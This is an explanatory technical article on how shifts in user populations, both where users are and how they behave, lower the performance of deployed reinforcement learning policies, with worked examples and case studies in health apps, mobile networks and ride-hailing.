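# Changes in user populations and the decline of deployed reinforcement learning policies

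## Background: how a deployed policy depends on its users

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Companies and researchers use policies to match drivers with passengers, allocate radio capacity in mobile networks, suggest code to programmers and decide when health apps send messages. In each case, the results depend partly on where users are, what they ask for and how they respond. A policy's user population is the set of users it encounters in a given period. A policy learns from one population and then serves another, and differences between the two can lower its performance even when the software has no faults.

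### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning in one app

Some phone apps decide, a few times a day, whether to send their user a prompt. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Dempsey, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial that aims to reduce sodium intake among people with high blood pressure. In one arm, a learning algorithm sends reminders when the participant is likely to open the app within 30 minutes. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes Oralytics, a similar app for toothbrushing that uses a Bluetooth toothbrush to record brushing quality.

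The state, *s*, is the information the app has about the user at each decision. It includes the time of day, recent visits to the app, and the number of prompts in the past week. The app then takes an action, *a*, which is 1 if it sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) uses this coding in a planned redesign of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. The plan has five decision times a day for 252 days, or 1,260 decisions per user.

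A reward follows each action. Suppose the reward is 1 if the user opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. The reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward for action *a* in state *s*, which here is the probability that the user opens the app in that time. Designers choose what to reward, and the choice is debatable. The HeartSteps plan uses a daily survey answer about commitment to being active. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions that rewards in this field are often short-term behavioural proxies, and that improving them may not improve anyone's health.

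The action also affects the next state. The transition probability *P*(*s*′∣*s*, *a*) is the chance that the next state is *s*′, given the present state and action. The HeartSteps designers expect users to disengage from the app if it notifies them too often, so a notification that prompts a visit now may reduce later visits. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (2025) applies this idea to a simulated user, whose habituation level rises with each message and falls when no message is sent.

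This model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the user reached that state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the Markov property. It is a strong assumption to make about people. If the app keeps no record of past prompts, a fresh user and a weary one can have the same recorded state yet respond quite differently.

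The remaining terms concern the long run. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the weight of later rewards: at γ = 0.9, a visit one decision later counts for 0.9 of a visit now, and two decisions later for 0.81. A policy π(*a*∣*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value function of a policy as the discounted reward it can expect to collect from a given state onward:

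V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ∣ s₀ = s ]

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same quantity with the first action fixed in advance. It splits into an immediate part and a later part:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′∣s, a) V^π(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′

For the app, the relevant comparison is between Q^π(s, 1), the long-run value of prompting, and Q^π(s, 0), the long-run value of not prompting. Chi and colleagues score the policy as a whole by averaging V^π over users' starting states, which have distribution ρ.

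### Where users enter the model

Users affect three terms in these formulas. The distribution ρ describes who signs up and in what condition, the transitions *P* describe how people change from one decision to the next, with or without a prompt, and the rewards *r* describe how they respond immediately. The designer chooses nearly everything else, including the list of actions, the discount factor and the event that counts as a success. The policy itself is only a stored rule for choosing actions and does not contain ρ, *P* or *r*. If users begin to respond differently, the true Q-values change but the stored rule does not, so the policy may keep prompting in states where not prompting has become the better choice.

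A user shift is a difference between the user population in the training data and the population the policy now serves. It has two main forms.

A spatial shift is a change in where users are or where their demand arises. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) discusses the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system must assign a driver to each incoming request, and names concerts, sporting events and large conferences as sources of demand unlike anything in earlier data. Suppose a matching policy has learned from ordinary evenings, and a stadium then empties at eleven at night. Each passenger may behave as passengers always have, but thousands of them are in one place and the drivers are elsewhere.

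A behavioural shift is a change in what users ask for, how often they come or how they respond to an action. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) notes that repeated prompts, like those from the prompting app, may cause habituation, especially when they arrive at inconvenient moments or vary too little. An app that learned from volunteers in their first fortnight may later serve people who have received prompts for six months. These people live in the same places and carry the same phones, but they open the app less often when prompted. Such a shift can be hard to identify in the records because, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out, a missing response may be a sign of disengagement.

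### What can change, and when

Researchers use "distributional shift" for several different things, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to sort them out. They start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in a state *s*, the system receives an observation *o* of it, an action *a* follows, and then come a next state *s*′ and a reward *r*. The joint probability of all five is a product of five factors:

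p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o∣s) p(a∣s, o) p(s′∣s, a) p(r∣s, a, s′)

Their definition of a distributional shift requires a difference in this joint probability between two situations and a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. At the start of an episode, the first factor is the initial-state distribution, which corresponds to ρ. At every later step, the previous transition produces the state.

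| Component | What it governs | A change of this kind in the prompting app |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | The state at the start of an episode | Most new sign-ups are now night-shift workers |
| Observation mechanism | What the system records of the true state | A phone update makes the activity sensor less accurate |
| Policy implementation | How the stored policy becomes an action | Engineers compress the policy, and rounding alters some choices |
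| Transition dynamics | The next state, given state and action | Users tire of prompts faster than before |
| Reward mechanism | The reward for a given step | Users give lower ratings to the same activity |

User shifts mainly affect the initial states, the transitions and the rewards. They can also affect the observations, for instance when users leave their phones at home, but most changes in observations come from devices and software. Which component changes depends on how the designer has set up the model. If the next state records whether the user opened the app, and each visit earns a reward of 1, then a population that starts ignoring prompts changes the transitions but not the reward rule. If the reward is a satisfaction rating, the same loss of interest may change the reward mechanism. The location of users can also enter the model in different ways. In a simulation that scatters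 users over a map at the start of each episode, a new pattern of positions is an initial-state shift. A ride-hailing service runs continuously without resetting, so a crowd gathering outside a stadium is a shift in the transitions.

The classification matters because learning algorithms cope better with some kinds of change than with others. Wibowo and colleagues tested this in a simulated 30 × 30 grid where an agent had to reach a target. They changed one component after 250 of 400 episodes and let learning continue. For DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, moving the starting positions cut the average success rate from 96% to 55%, while setting the obstacles in motion cut it only to 80%. For PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, moving obstacles did more harm than new starting positions, cutting the rate from 73% to 46% rather than 59%. These figures are averages over five runs that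 varied a good deal, and the toy problem had no users. Still, they suggest that a system that has coped with new users may fail when existing users change their habits.

The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they happen. An app trained on trial volunteers and then released to the public faces a change between training and deployment, which Wibowo and colleagues call the out-of-distribution regime. If the public's habits then change over the winter, that change happens during operation, which they call the non-stationary regime. A system that faces both is in the combined regime. When they classify published experiments, they use the non-stationary label only for cases where learning continues after the change, so a policy whose users change after it has stopped learning fits the scheme a little awkwardly. For such a policy, it is best to state separately when the users changed and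 whether the policy has learned from them since.

Researchers disagree about how to classify changes that the policy itself causes. Behdin and colleagues count it as non-stationarity when a recommender system alters its users' tastes by repeatedly suggesting the same content. Wibowo and colleagues would call this a shift only if the rule behind the change is new. In their example, an obstacle moves one cell at every step, so the observations keep changing, but there is no shift until the obstacle begins to move in some other way. By that standard, a user who tires of prompts at the usual rate is an ordinary transition, and a shift begins only when users tire at a different rate. This stricter view is tidier, but it helps only if the state includes the user's weariness. Otherwise, the app's records look the same whether users tire at the usual rate or a different one.

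"Distribution shift" can also refer to a problem that involves no change in users. In offline training, a policy learns from a fixed set of logs produced by an earlier policy. Suppose the earlier policy never sent prompts after nine in the evening. The new policy may come to favour ten o'clock because it could only estimate the value of late prompts by extrapolating from those sent earlier in the day. It then performs worse in deployment than its training results suggested, even if its users are the same people as in the logs. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, use "distribution shift" for this case, in which a policy picks actions that are rare in its data. Wibowo and colleagues class it as a gap in coverage and exclude it from their sources of shift, since no mechanism has changed. The distinction matters in practice because newer logs from the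 same policy would leave the gap open, whereas trying some late prompts would begin to close it.

### Train, freeze, retrain

The algorithms in LowSalt4Life 2 and Oralytics learn during the trial, but according to Behdin and colleagues, most deployed systems do not learn after release. Their developers train a policy, freeze it on release and retrain it once its performance falls below a level that human experts consider acceptable. Behdin and colleagues call this the "train-then-fix" paradigm and draw its performance over time as a sawtooth, with a slow decline followed by a jump at each retraining. The drawing is an illustration rather than measured data, and they use it to argue that a deployed policy should never stop learning. Freezing a policy lets engineers test it thoroughly before release, knowing that it will not change afterwards. It also worked for some of the field's best-known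 successes, such as the Go program AlphaGo and a controller for stratospheric balloons. Behdin and colleagues observe, however, that those environments were stable or easy to simulate, or that the deployments were short or narrow in scope. A service whose users change can seldom rely on any of these conditions.

*RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) sets out a life cycle for reinforcement learning in Open RAN, a design for the radio part of a mobile network that lets operators combine equipment and software from different suppliers. A live network keeps changing, both for internal reasons, such as new device settings or additional control programs, and for external ones, such as changes in user behaviour and seasonal effects on radio signals. Each of these modifies the Markov decision process in which the policy acts, so a policy that suited the old process is likely to do worse in the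 new one. Li and colleagues call this gradual decline "model decay" and expect it to show in the reward that the policy receives.

Li and colleagues propose retraining the policy when the reward drops below a preset threshold. They also consider letting it learn in the live network, but warn that this requires exploration, which means trying actions on paying customers without knowing how well they will work. The threshold is simple and takes few resources to apply, but a drop in reward is not enough to tell whether the users, the equipment or the season caused it, or whether another policy would do better with the current users. Li and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They note that cumulative reward gives no comparison with other methods, and suggest periodic A/B tests in which the policy and a well-understood baseline each control part of the service.

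Practice had not moved far beyond this by August 2026, at least in research on mobile networks. Lu and colleagues still list model decay as one of the special concerns of running reinforcement learning in a network. They distinguish retraining on a schedule from retraining after a detected change. They find that studies of reinforcement learning for Open RAN have not compared the two or demonstrated the whole process, from detecting a change to validating the new policy.

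## Work out how a change in users lowers performance

When a deployed policy's reward falls, the policy may be out of date, or its users may have become harder to serve. Retraining helps only if the policy is out of date. Often both have happened, and the reward curve shows only their combined effect.

### Reward as an average over users

Suppose that users fall into types, written *u*, and that a share ρ(*u*) of the population belongs to each type. Let *J*_u(π) be the discounted reward that policy π can expect from a user of type *u*. Its reward over the whole population is then

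J(π; ρ) = Σ ρ(u) J_u(π), with the sum running over all types

This is the same ρ as before, except that the starting state now includes the user's type. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines expected return this way, as an average over the "contexts" a policy may meet. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) gives each person or group its own transitions, rewards and starting states, and describes a population policy as one that maximises the weighted average.

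If a policy is frozen and only the mix of users changes, each *J*_u(π) stays the same and the total changes linearly with the users' shares. The size of the change depends on how unequally the policy serves the different types. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment*, simulated a course with a tutoring program. Their "A students" nearly always pass without help, their "D students" almost never do, and the reward combines grades, passing and the free time that students keep. A program that never tutors earned 1.117 from A students and 0.479 from D students. For a class with half of each, the formula gives 0.798, and the simulated class earned 0.794. A program that tutors whenever it can earned 1.023 and 0.952. Replacing a class of A students with the mixed class therefore lowered the reward by 0.32 for the program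 that never tutors and by only 0.03 for the one that tutors whenever it can.

Average performance can also be high while the policy fails a small group of users, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* warns. The failure lowers the average noticeably only when that group grows.

### The prompting example

Take the prompting app at a single decision, with invented numbers. A prompt earns 1.0 from a responsive user and −0.6 from a tired one, whom it merely annoys. Sending nothing earns 0. The app cannot tell the two types apart, so it has to treat everyone alike. If a share *p* of users is responsive, always prompting earns

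1.0 × p − 0.6 × (1 − p) = 1.6p − 0.6

This is positive when *p* is above 37.5%. Below that, the app does better to send nothing. Prompting a random half of users doesn't help, since it earns half of what always prompting earns.

Suppose the app learned to prompt everyone when 80% of users were responsive, and then froze.

| Responsive users | Always prompting | Best policy that cannot see the type | Best policy that can see the type | Unavoidable loss since 80% | Recoverable loss |
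|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.12 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

At 50%, the app has lost more than two thirds of its reward, but prompting everyone is still the best it can do, so retraining would produce the same policy. At 30%, prompting does more harm than good, and retraining would recover 0.12 of the lost reward by teaching the app to stop prompting. No policy with the same information could recover the other 0.68.

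In general, let *J**(ρ) be the best reward that any policy can earn from population ρ with the same observations and actions. Write ρ₀ for the old population, ρ₁ for the new one and π₀ for the current policy. Then

unavoidable loss = J*(ρ₀) − J*(ρ₁)

recoverable loss = J*(ρ₁) − J(π₀; ρ₁)

If π₀ was optimal for the old population, these add up to the whole fall in reward. If it wasn't, the recoverable loss also includes π₀'s shortfall on the old population, so the sum exceeds the fall by that amount.

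Reward can also stay level while the recoverable loss grows large. Suppose the app learned never to prompt because only 30% of users were responsive during training. If that share then rises to 80%, the app still earns 0, while a retrained policy would earn 0.68. An operator who retrains only when reward drops would never retrain this app.

A change in the best action is also a weak reason to retrain. At 37%, just below the switch, the best action is to send nothing, but an app that keeps prompting loses only 0.008 per decision. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* notes that small differences in value near such a boundary can reverse the best action, and that quite different environments can have the same best policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) defines hidden sub-populations by their value functions because groups with different transitions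 and rewards may have the same values.

The loss can be split in roughly the same way for learned policies in the tutoring simulation. Jiang and colleagues trained a tutor with DQN on a typical class, where it earned 1.064. When they gave it the class of half A and half D students, it earned 0.899 and the pass rate fell from 96% to 71%. A DQN tutor trained on the mixed class earned 1.020 there. On these figures, about 0.12 of the 0.17 fall was recoverable and about 0.04 was not. The split is only an estimate, because it uses the tutor trained on the mixed class in place of the best possible policy. If a better policy exists for that class, more of the loss was recoverable. Training was also unstable, and Jiang and colleagues kept the best-scoring version from each run.

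In the same simulation, the tutor trained on the mixed class earned slightly more reward when it moved to the typical class (1.028, up from 1.020), although it was 0.037 behind the tutor trained for that class. Each tutor used a separate model to estimate what a student knew. Giving the old policy a model fitted to the mixed class did not improve its reward, which was 0.892, so the loss came from the policy's choices and not from the estimates of what students knew.

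### When users share capacity

The mixture formula assumes that a user's result depends on that user and the policy, not on who the other users are. This assumption holds for students in the simulated course, but generally not for passengers or phone users.

In a simple example, two base stations, the masts that connect phones to a mobile network, can each carry 100 megabits per second. Each station divides this equally among its connected phones, and a phone counts as well served if it gets at least 8 megabits per second. With ten phones at each station, every phone gets 10, so the success rate is 100% at both. The mixture formula therefore predicts 100% however the 20 phones are divided between the stations. But if 18 phones connect to one station, they get only 5.6 each, and the success rate falls to 10% because only the two phones at the other station are well served.

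The correct formula has the population on both sides:

J(π; ρ) = Σ ρ(u) J_u(π; ρ)

Even this leaves out the total number of users. Doubling the phones at both stations halves every rate without changing the shares. Results recorded for each type under the old population therefore predict the new one poorly, even after reweighting. The loss can still be split into recoverable and unavoidable parts, because that split compares whole populations. If six of the 18 phones at the crowded station can also reach the quiet one, a policy that moves them restores the success rate to 100%. If none can, and the policy controls only which station each phone uses, the whole loss is unavoidable.

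*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) describes this trade-off in a cellular simulator, where connecting a user to several stations can raise that user's data rate, but sharing resources lowers everyone's. Statisticians call the missing condition the stable unit treatment value assumption. It requires that the treatment of one customer not influence the outcome for another. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) examines this assumption for markets where customers choose among listings and finds that it holds in the limit of very low demand. The simple formula may therefore work well enough when there is plenty of spare capacity, as in the base station example, where problems start only when a thirteenth phone joins a station.

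In ride-hailing, the effect also carries over from one request to the next. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (2022) uses a simulator of Manhattan in which each change to the dispatch rule alters which drivers are free for later passengers and where those drivers are. A comparison that ignored this gave a heavily biased estimate of the rule's effect. The calculation is easier if users affect one another only through some total, such as the number of available drivers. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) makes this assumption for ride-sharing, using a mean-field model, which replaces the many individual interactions with their combined effect.

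That combined effect can still depend on who makes up the population. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) studies this at Amazon, where the agents are products rather than people. Each product has its own ordering policy, and the products compete for the capacity to receive deliveries. When a planner announces a cost for that capacity, each policy cuts its orders by a different amount, so two sets of products with similar totals can respond differently to the same cost. One forecasting model used only population-level summary features, and its average error rose from about 13% on the usual mix to more than 20% when the mix shifted strongly towards high-demand or low-demand products. The error of a model that also received a compact description of the mix stayed near 10% through moderate shifts. Wang and colleagues made the shifts larger than natural drift as a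 stress test.

However, a policy can keep its advantage even when users share capacity. In *Cells on Autopilot* (2026), a frozen policy trained with 500 simulated phones beat a conventional rule at every load tested from 100 to 1,000 phones.

### When the states change but the best policy does not

A new mix of users changes how often the policy meets each state. It need not change the best action in any of them. The optimal Q-function, *Q**(*s*, *a*), is the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

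Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′∣s, a) max Q*(s′, a′), with the sum running over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′

The best action in each state is the one with the highest *Q**. The equation for *Q** contains the rewards and the transitions, but not how many users are in state *s* or how often they get there. If only those frequencies change, *Q** stays the same, and a policy that was optimal in every state remains so. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction between changes that matter for decisions and changes that don't, and bases a statistical test on it.

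If the prompting app could detect which users are tired, it would prompt only the responsive ones. If the responsive share then fell from 80% to 30%, the app's reward would fall from 0.80 to 0.30. This loss of 0.50 would be unavoidable, and retraining would not help, because the right action for each kind of user would be the same as before.

This reasoning holds only if the policy is optimal everywhere, even in states that hardly came up in training, and trained policies seldom are. If night-shift workers made up 2% of the training data and are 30% of users now, the policy learned how to treat them from few examples. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the underlying prediction problem. They assume that the correct answers stay fixed while the inputs change, and measure the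 change by the density ratio, the largest factor by which any input has become more common, which is 15 in this example. In their bound, the effective sample size shrinks by that factor, so 15,000 training examples count as about 1,000. More data would fix this problem, even data from the old population, as long as it included enough night-shift workers.

More data does not help if the model is too simple to represent the right values. Suppose some setting of the model is never wrong by more than 0.1 for any user, so its mean squared error is at most 0.01. Ordinary least-squares training may instead select a setting that is perfect for common users and badly wrong for rare ones, because its average error over the training data is the same or slightly lower. Amortila and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the mean squared error on the new population can reach almost the density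 ratio times 0.01. In this case that is 0.15, or a typical error of nearly 0.4. They also give a training method that avoids this amplification without any knowledge of the new population.

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, built a small example in which such errors reverse the decisions. The program must choose an action in each of two states. In state 1, action 1 is right and is worth about 100. In state 2, the same action is wrong and is worth -35, while action 2 is worth 30. The model has too few parameters to represent both values of action 1 separately, so it uses a single number, *w*, and predicts *w* in state 1 and 1.25*w* in state 2. Training sets *w* to a compromise between the two values that depends on how much of the data comes from each state.

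With an even split, *w* is about 22 and both decisions are right, though only just. If state 1 supplies more than about 52% of the data for action 1, *w* passes 24, and the model wrongly prefers action 1 in state 2 because 1.25*w* is above 30. Above about 65%, the inflated value of state 2 also leads the model to go there from state 1, so both decisions are wrong. If state 1 supplies less than about 48%, *w* is too low and the model chooses wrongly in state 1 instead. The rewards and transitions are the same throughout. Retraining a limited model on a new mix of users can therefore worsen a deployed system's decisions for users who have not changed.

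When user types are hidden, a change in the mix of users looks like a change in rewards. If the prompting app does not record which users are tired, all its users share one recorded state, and the apparent reward for prompting in that state is 1.6*p* − 0.6, where *p* is the share of responsive users. A change in *p* changes the average response, and may change the best action, even if no individual user changes. It also changes the apparent transition probabilities. If 95% of responsive users and 60% of tired ones keep the app for another week, the apparent retention rate is 88% when 80% of users are responsive and 70.5% when 30% are. Whether a shift in users changes *Q** therefore depends partly on what the designer chose to record.

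*IntelligentPooling* (2020) tests an algorithm on two hidden groups of users in a simulation built from the first HeartSteps trial, which had 41 sedentary adults. The app chooses between an activity suggestion and a short message discouraging sitting still. The suggestion is the better choice in 75% of situations for one group and only 25% for the other. An algorithm that learned one set of parameters for everyone treated the groups nearly alike, sending the suggestion 49% of the time to the first and 46% to the second. IntelligentPooling, which adds a personal adjustment learned from each user's responses, separated the groups more clearly, at 59% and 36%, but still fell well short of the ideal.

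In the prompting example, even one past response would help. Suppose the app records whether a user opened the previous prompt, which 80% of responsive users and 10% of tired users do. If 30% of users are responsive, prompting only those who opened it earns about 0.20, compared with 0 for the best policy without this record and 0.30 for a policy that observes the user's type directly. Retraining on the old observations cannot achieve this gain, so it does not count as recoverable loss. An operator who finds that most of a loss is unavoidable may therefore do better to look for a new observation than to keep changing the policy.

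A hidden change can also leave the observations looking the same. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera reports the side correctly. Later, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera is mirrored, so the camera still reports "left" 70% of the time.

### How small changes accumulate

Over a long series of decisions, a slight change in how users move between states can build up. To measure such a change, take the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the next state: the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Suppose this distance is at most ε in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 and do not change. Then the value of a fixed policy changes by at most

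γε / (1 − γ)²

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this type by adding up one-step errors. A user can be worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). At each step, the change redirects at most a fraction ε of the probability to different states, and each redirection alters the remaining value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the one-step error is at most ε/(1 − γ). The weights on successive steps shrink as γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this sum by the largest one-step error gives the formula, γε/(1 − γ)².

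Researchers call this result the simulation lemma, because they first used it to compare a learned model with the real environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it is far too pessimistic when γ is close to 1, and derive the smallest bound that is always valid. For unchanged rewards, theirs is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The table shows both bounds for a 2% change in transitions. The last column gives the largest effect that a change of 0.02 in every reward could have if the transitions stayed fixed.

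| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Standard bound, ε = 0.02 | Lobel and Parr's bound, ε = 0.02 | Rewards change by 0.02 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 66 | 2 |

At γ = 0.99, the standard bound is nearly twice the largest possible value, so it rules nothing out. It is too large because its derivation includes the same probability more than once. Adding 2% for each step gives a total of 200% of the users redirected after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the part of the two distributions that still agrees. This part shrinks by at most 2% of itself at each step, so at least 13% is left after 100 steps.

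Their worst case resembles an app losing its users. Before the change, every user stays and yields a reward of 1 at each step. Afterwards, 2% of the remaining users leave for good at each step and yield nothing more. With γ = 0.99, the value of a user drops from 100 to about 34. Lowering the reward by 0.02 does far less harm because it removes only that small amount at each step, whereas a user who leaves yields no reward at any later step. For a service that plans far ahead, a small rise in the rate at which users leave may therefore matter more than a visible drop in how much they enjoy each visit.

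These bounds limit how much one policy's performance can differ between two populations. The recoverable loss is the gap between two policies in the new population, and Lobel and Parr show that it is at most twice the bound. At γ = 0.9, a policy that was optimal before a 2% change in transitions can fall behind the new optimum by at most about 3.1 out of 10. At γ = 0.99, the doubled bound is 132 out of 100, so it again rules nothing out.

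The actual loss can be much smaller than these limits. It is zero if the redirected users end up in states that are worth just as much. The proof also weights each one-step error by how often the policy visits that state, so even a drastic change lowers performance only slightly if it affects only users the policy rarely serves.

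## Assess changes in where users are

In mobile networks and ride-hailing, the effect of an action depends partly on where users are. When users move, the same instruction to a base station or a driver can have a different effect, even if people make the same requests at the same times.

### How position enters the decision

A mobile network divides its territory into cells, each covering one area on one frequency. A policy that balances load between cells usually sets thresholds and leaves the phones to react. In the system that Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Reuse for Communication Load Balancing in Unseen Traffic Scenarios*, describe, a phone in use moves from cell *i* to cell *j* when

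F_j > F_i + a_ij + H

Here *F* is the signal quality that the phone measures, *H* is a margin that stops phones from switching back and forth, and *a*_ij is an offset that the policy controls. Lowering the offset pushes phones towards cell *j*. The number that move depends on how many are near the boundary, where the two signals are about equally good. A reduction in the offset that normally moves ten phones may move sixty if a street market opens along that boundary, and cell *j* then becomes the congested one. Phones farther from a cell also usually have a weaker signal, so they need more of its capacity to receive the same data.

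An aerial base station is a drone that provides wireless coverage, and its policy chooses where it hovers. Moving closer to some users takes it farther from others, so the best position depends on where all the users are and how much data each one wants.

In ride-hailing, position matters at both ends of a trip. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a system at the ride-hailing company DiDi that matches drivers with passengers every two seconds. It stores a value *V* for each location, which estimates what a driver there will go on to earn. In its simplest form, the score for a trip from *s* to *s*′ with fare *r* is

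r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The deployed version also weights these terms, subtracts a penalty for business concerns such as a long pickup, and multiplies the result by the probability that the trip goes ahead.

Suppose a driver's present location is worth 8 and γ is 0.9. A fare of 8 to the city centre, which is worth 12, scores 8 + 10.8 − 8 = 10.8. A fare of 10 to the stadium district, which is worth 5, scores 6.5, so the policy chooses the centre. On the night of a concert, the true values of the two districts may be swapped. The centre trip should then score 4.5 and the stadium trip 12.8, but a policy with a fixed table of values would still choose the centre.

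### Samsung's 21 traffic patterns

Xu and colleagues, at Samsung, tested how well load-balancing policies carry over from one traffic pattern to another. They collected a week of hourly traffic from 21 four-cell sectors of a working network and tuned a simulator to match it. Some simulated phones are clustered in spots that change every hour. The others start evenly spread, and all of them wander at an average of 3 metres per second. The simulation has seven base stations, and the policies control one sector.

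A clustering algorithm sorted the 21 patterns into three groups: heavy traffic on the first cell, heavy traffic on the fourth cell, and light traffic overall. Xu and colleagues picked three patterns at random from each group for training and kept the other 12 for testing. They used PPO to train one policy on each of the nine training patterns. Every hour, a policy observes the number of active phones, the bandwidth in use and the throughput of each cell over the past four hours, and resets the thresholds. The reward combines the cells' average throughput, the throughput of the slowest cell, the evenness between cells and the share of cells that are not congested. Each policy learned from 200,000 hourly interactions, which would take almost 23 years to collect from a single live sector.

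The nine policies form a policy bank, a stored set of policies trained for different conditions. Xu and colleagues also trained a single policy on all nine patterns. They compared both with a fixed rule, which uses the same thresholds everywhere, and an adaptive rule, which changes them with the load.

On some patterns, the worst policy in the bank scored far below the fixed rule. The single policy trained on all nine patterns also did worse than the fixed rule on some test patterns. The bank always contained at least one policy that beat both the fixed rule and the single policy, even on patterns that none of its policies had been trained on, but it was difficult to know which one to use.

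Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network, the selector, to make that choice. It estimates which of the nine training patterns the previous day's traffic most resembles and picks the policy trained on that pattern for the coming day. To produce its training data, they ran the fixed rule and all nine policies for a week on each training pattern. In the tests, the fixed rule ran on the first day because the selector had no earlier traffic to use. The table gives the average reward over the remaining six days.

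| Method | Average reward on the 12 test patterns |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on each test pattern | 0.456 |
| Best policy in the bank, chosen with hindsight | 0.452 |
| Selector | 0.446 |
| Random choice from the bank each day | 0.426 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.422 |
| Fixed rule | 0.403 |

If the newly trained policy is close to the best available, choosing a policy at random from the bank has a recoverable loss of about 0.030. The selector removes 0.020 of this, or two thirds, without training on the new pattern. However, one of the two rules scored highest on some test patterns, especially those with heavy traffic on the fourth cell.

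In another test, the traffic pattern changed every three days. On the day of each change, the selector still relied on traffic from the old pattern, and it sometimes did worse than a policy chosen on the first day and kept. It recovered the next day and earned more overall.

These results show how much performance drops when a policy runs on the wrong pattern, but not how much of the drop comes from users' positions. The patterns also differ in the number of phones and in the size and timing of their requests, and they come from different sectors, whereas an operator facing a spatial shift has one sector whose users have changed.

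### How many layouts a policy needs

*Traffic-Aware UAV Placement using a Generalizable Deep Reinforcement Learning Methodology* (Almeida, Campos and Ricardo, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of position, because total demand in its simulation never changes. A drone serves three users in a square 500 metres across. In each layout, the users' positions and their shares of 40 megabits per second of traffic are random. The reward combines throughput, delay and lost data. The baseline ignores traffic and puts the drone where its average distance to the users is smallest.

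Every policy trained for 10,000 episodes and was then tested on the same 500 layouts. The specialised policies had trained on those 500 layouts, 20 times each. Some general policies trained once on each of 10,000 other layouts, and others trained 20 times on each of 500 other layouts. The general policies with 10,000 layouts did about as well as the specialised ones. In the layouts with the most uneven demand and the most scattered users, both kinds earned about 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the baseline. The general policies with only 500 layouts never beat the baseline, however long they trained.

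The specialised policies also had only 500 layouts, so the number of layouts alone does not explain that failure. Their test contained the layouts they had practised on, whereas the other policies failed on new layouts from the same random process, even though the population had not changed. An operator who suspects a spatial shift should therefore first test the policy on fresh layouts of the old population. If it fails there too, the users' movement may not be the cause. The simulation is also simplified in that users stand still during an episode and the drone reaches each new position instantly.

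The policy in *Cells on Autopilot*, which sets thresholds for idle phones, needed only 100 training layouts. It beat the operator's rule on 100 new layouts, and by a similar margin in another part of the same Brazilian city, where the masts were in different positions but the number of masts and cells was the same. One likely reason is that the policy observes the load on each cell as a ratio, and many different maps of users produce the same loads, whereas Almeida and colleagues' drone observes the map itself. The phones in this simulation do not move during a run either. No policy was retrained for the second area, so it is unknown how much performance retraining would recover there.

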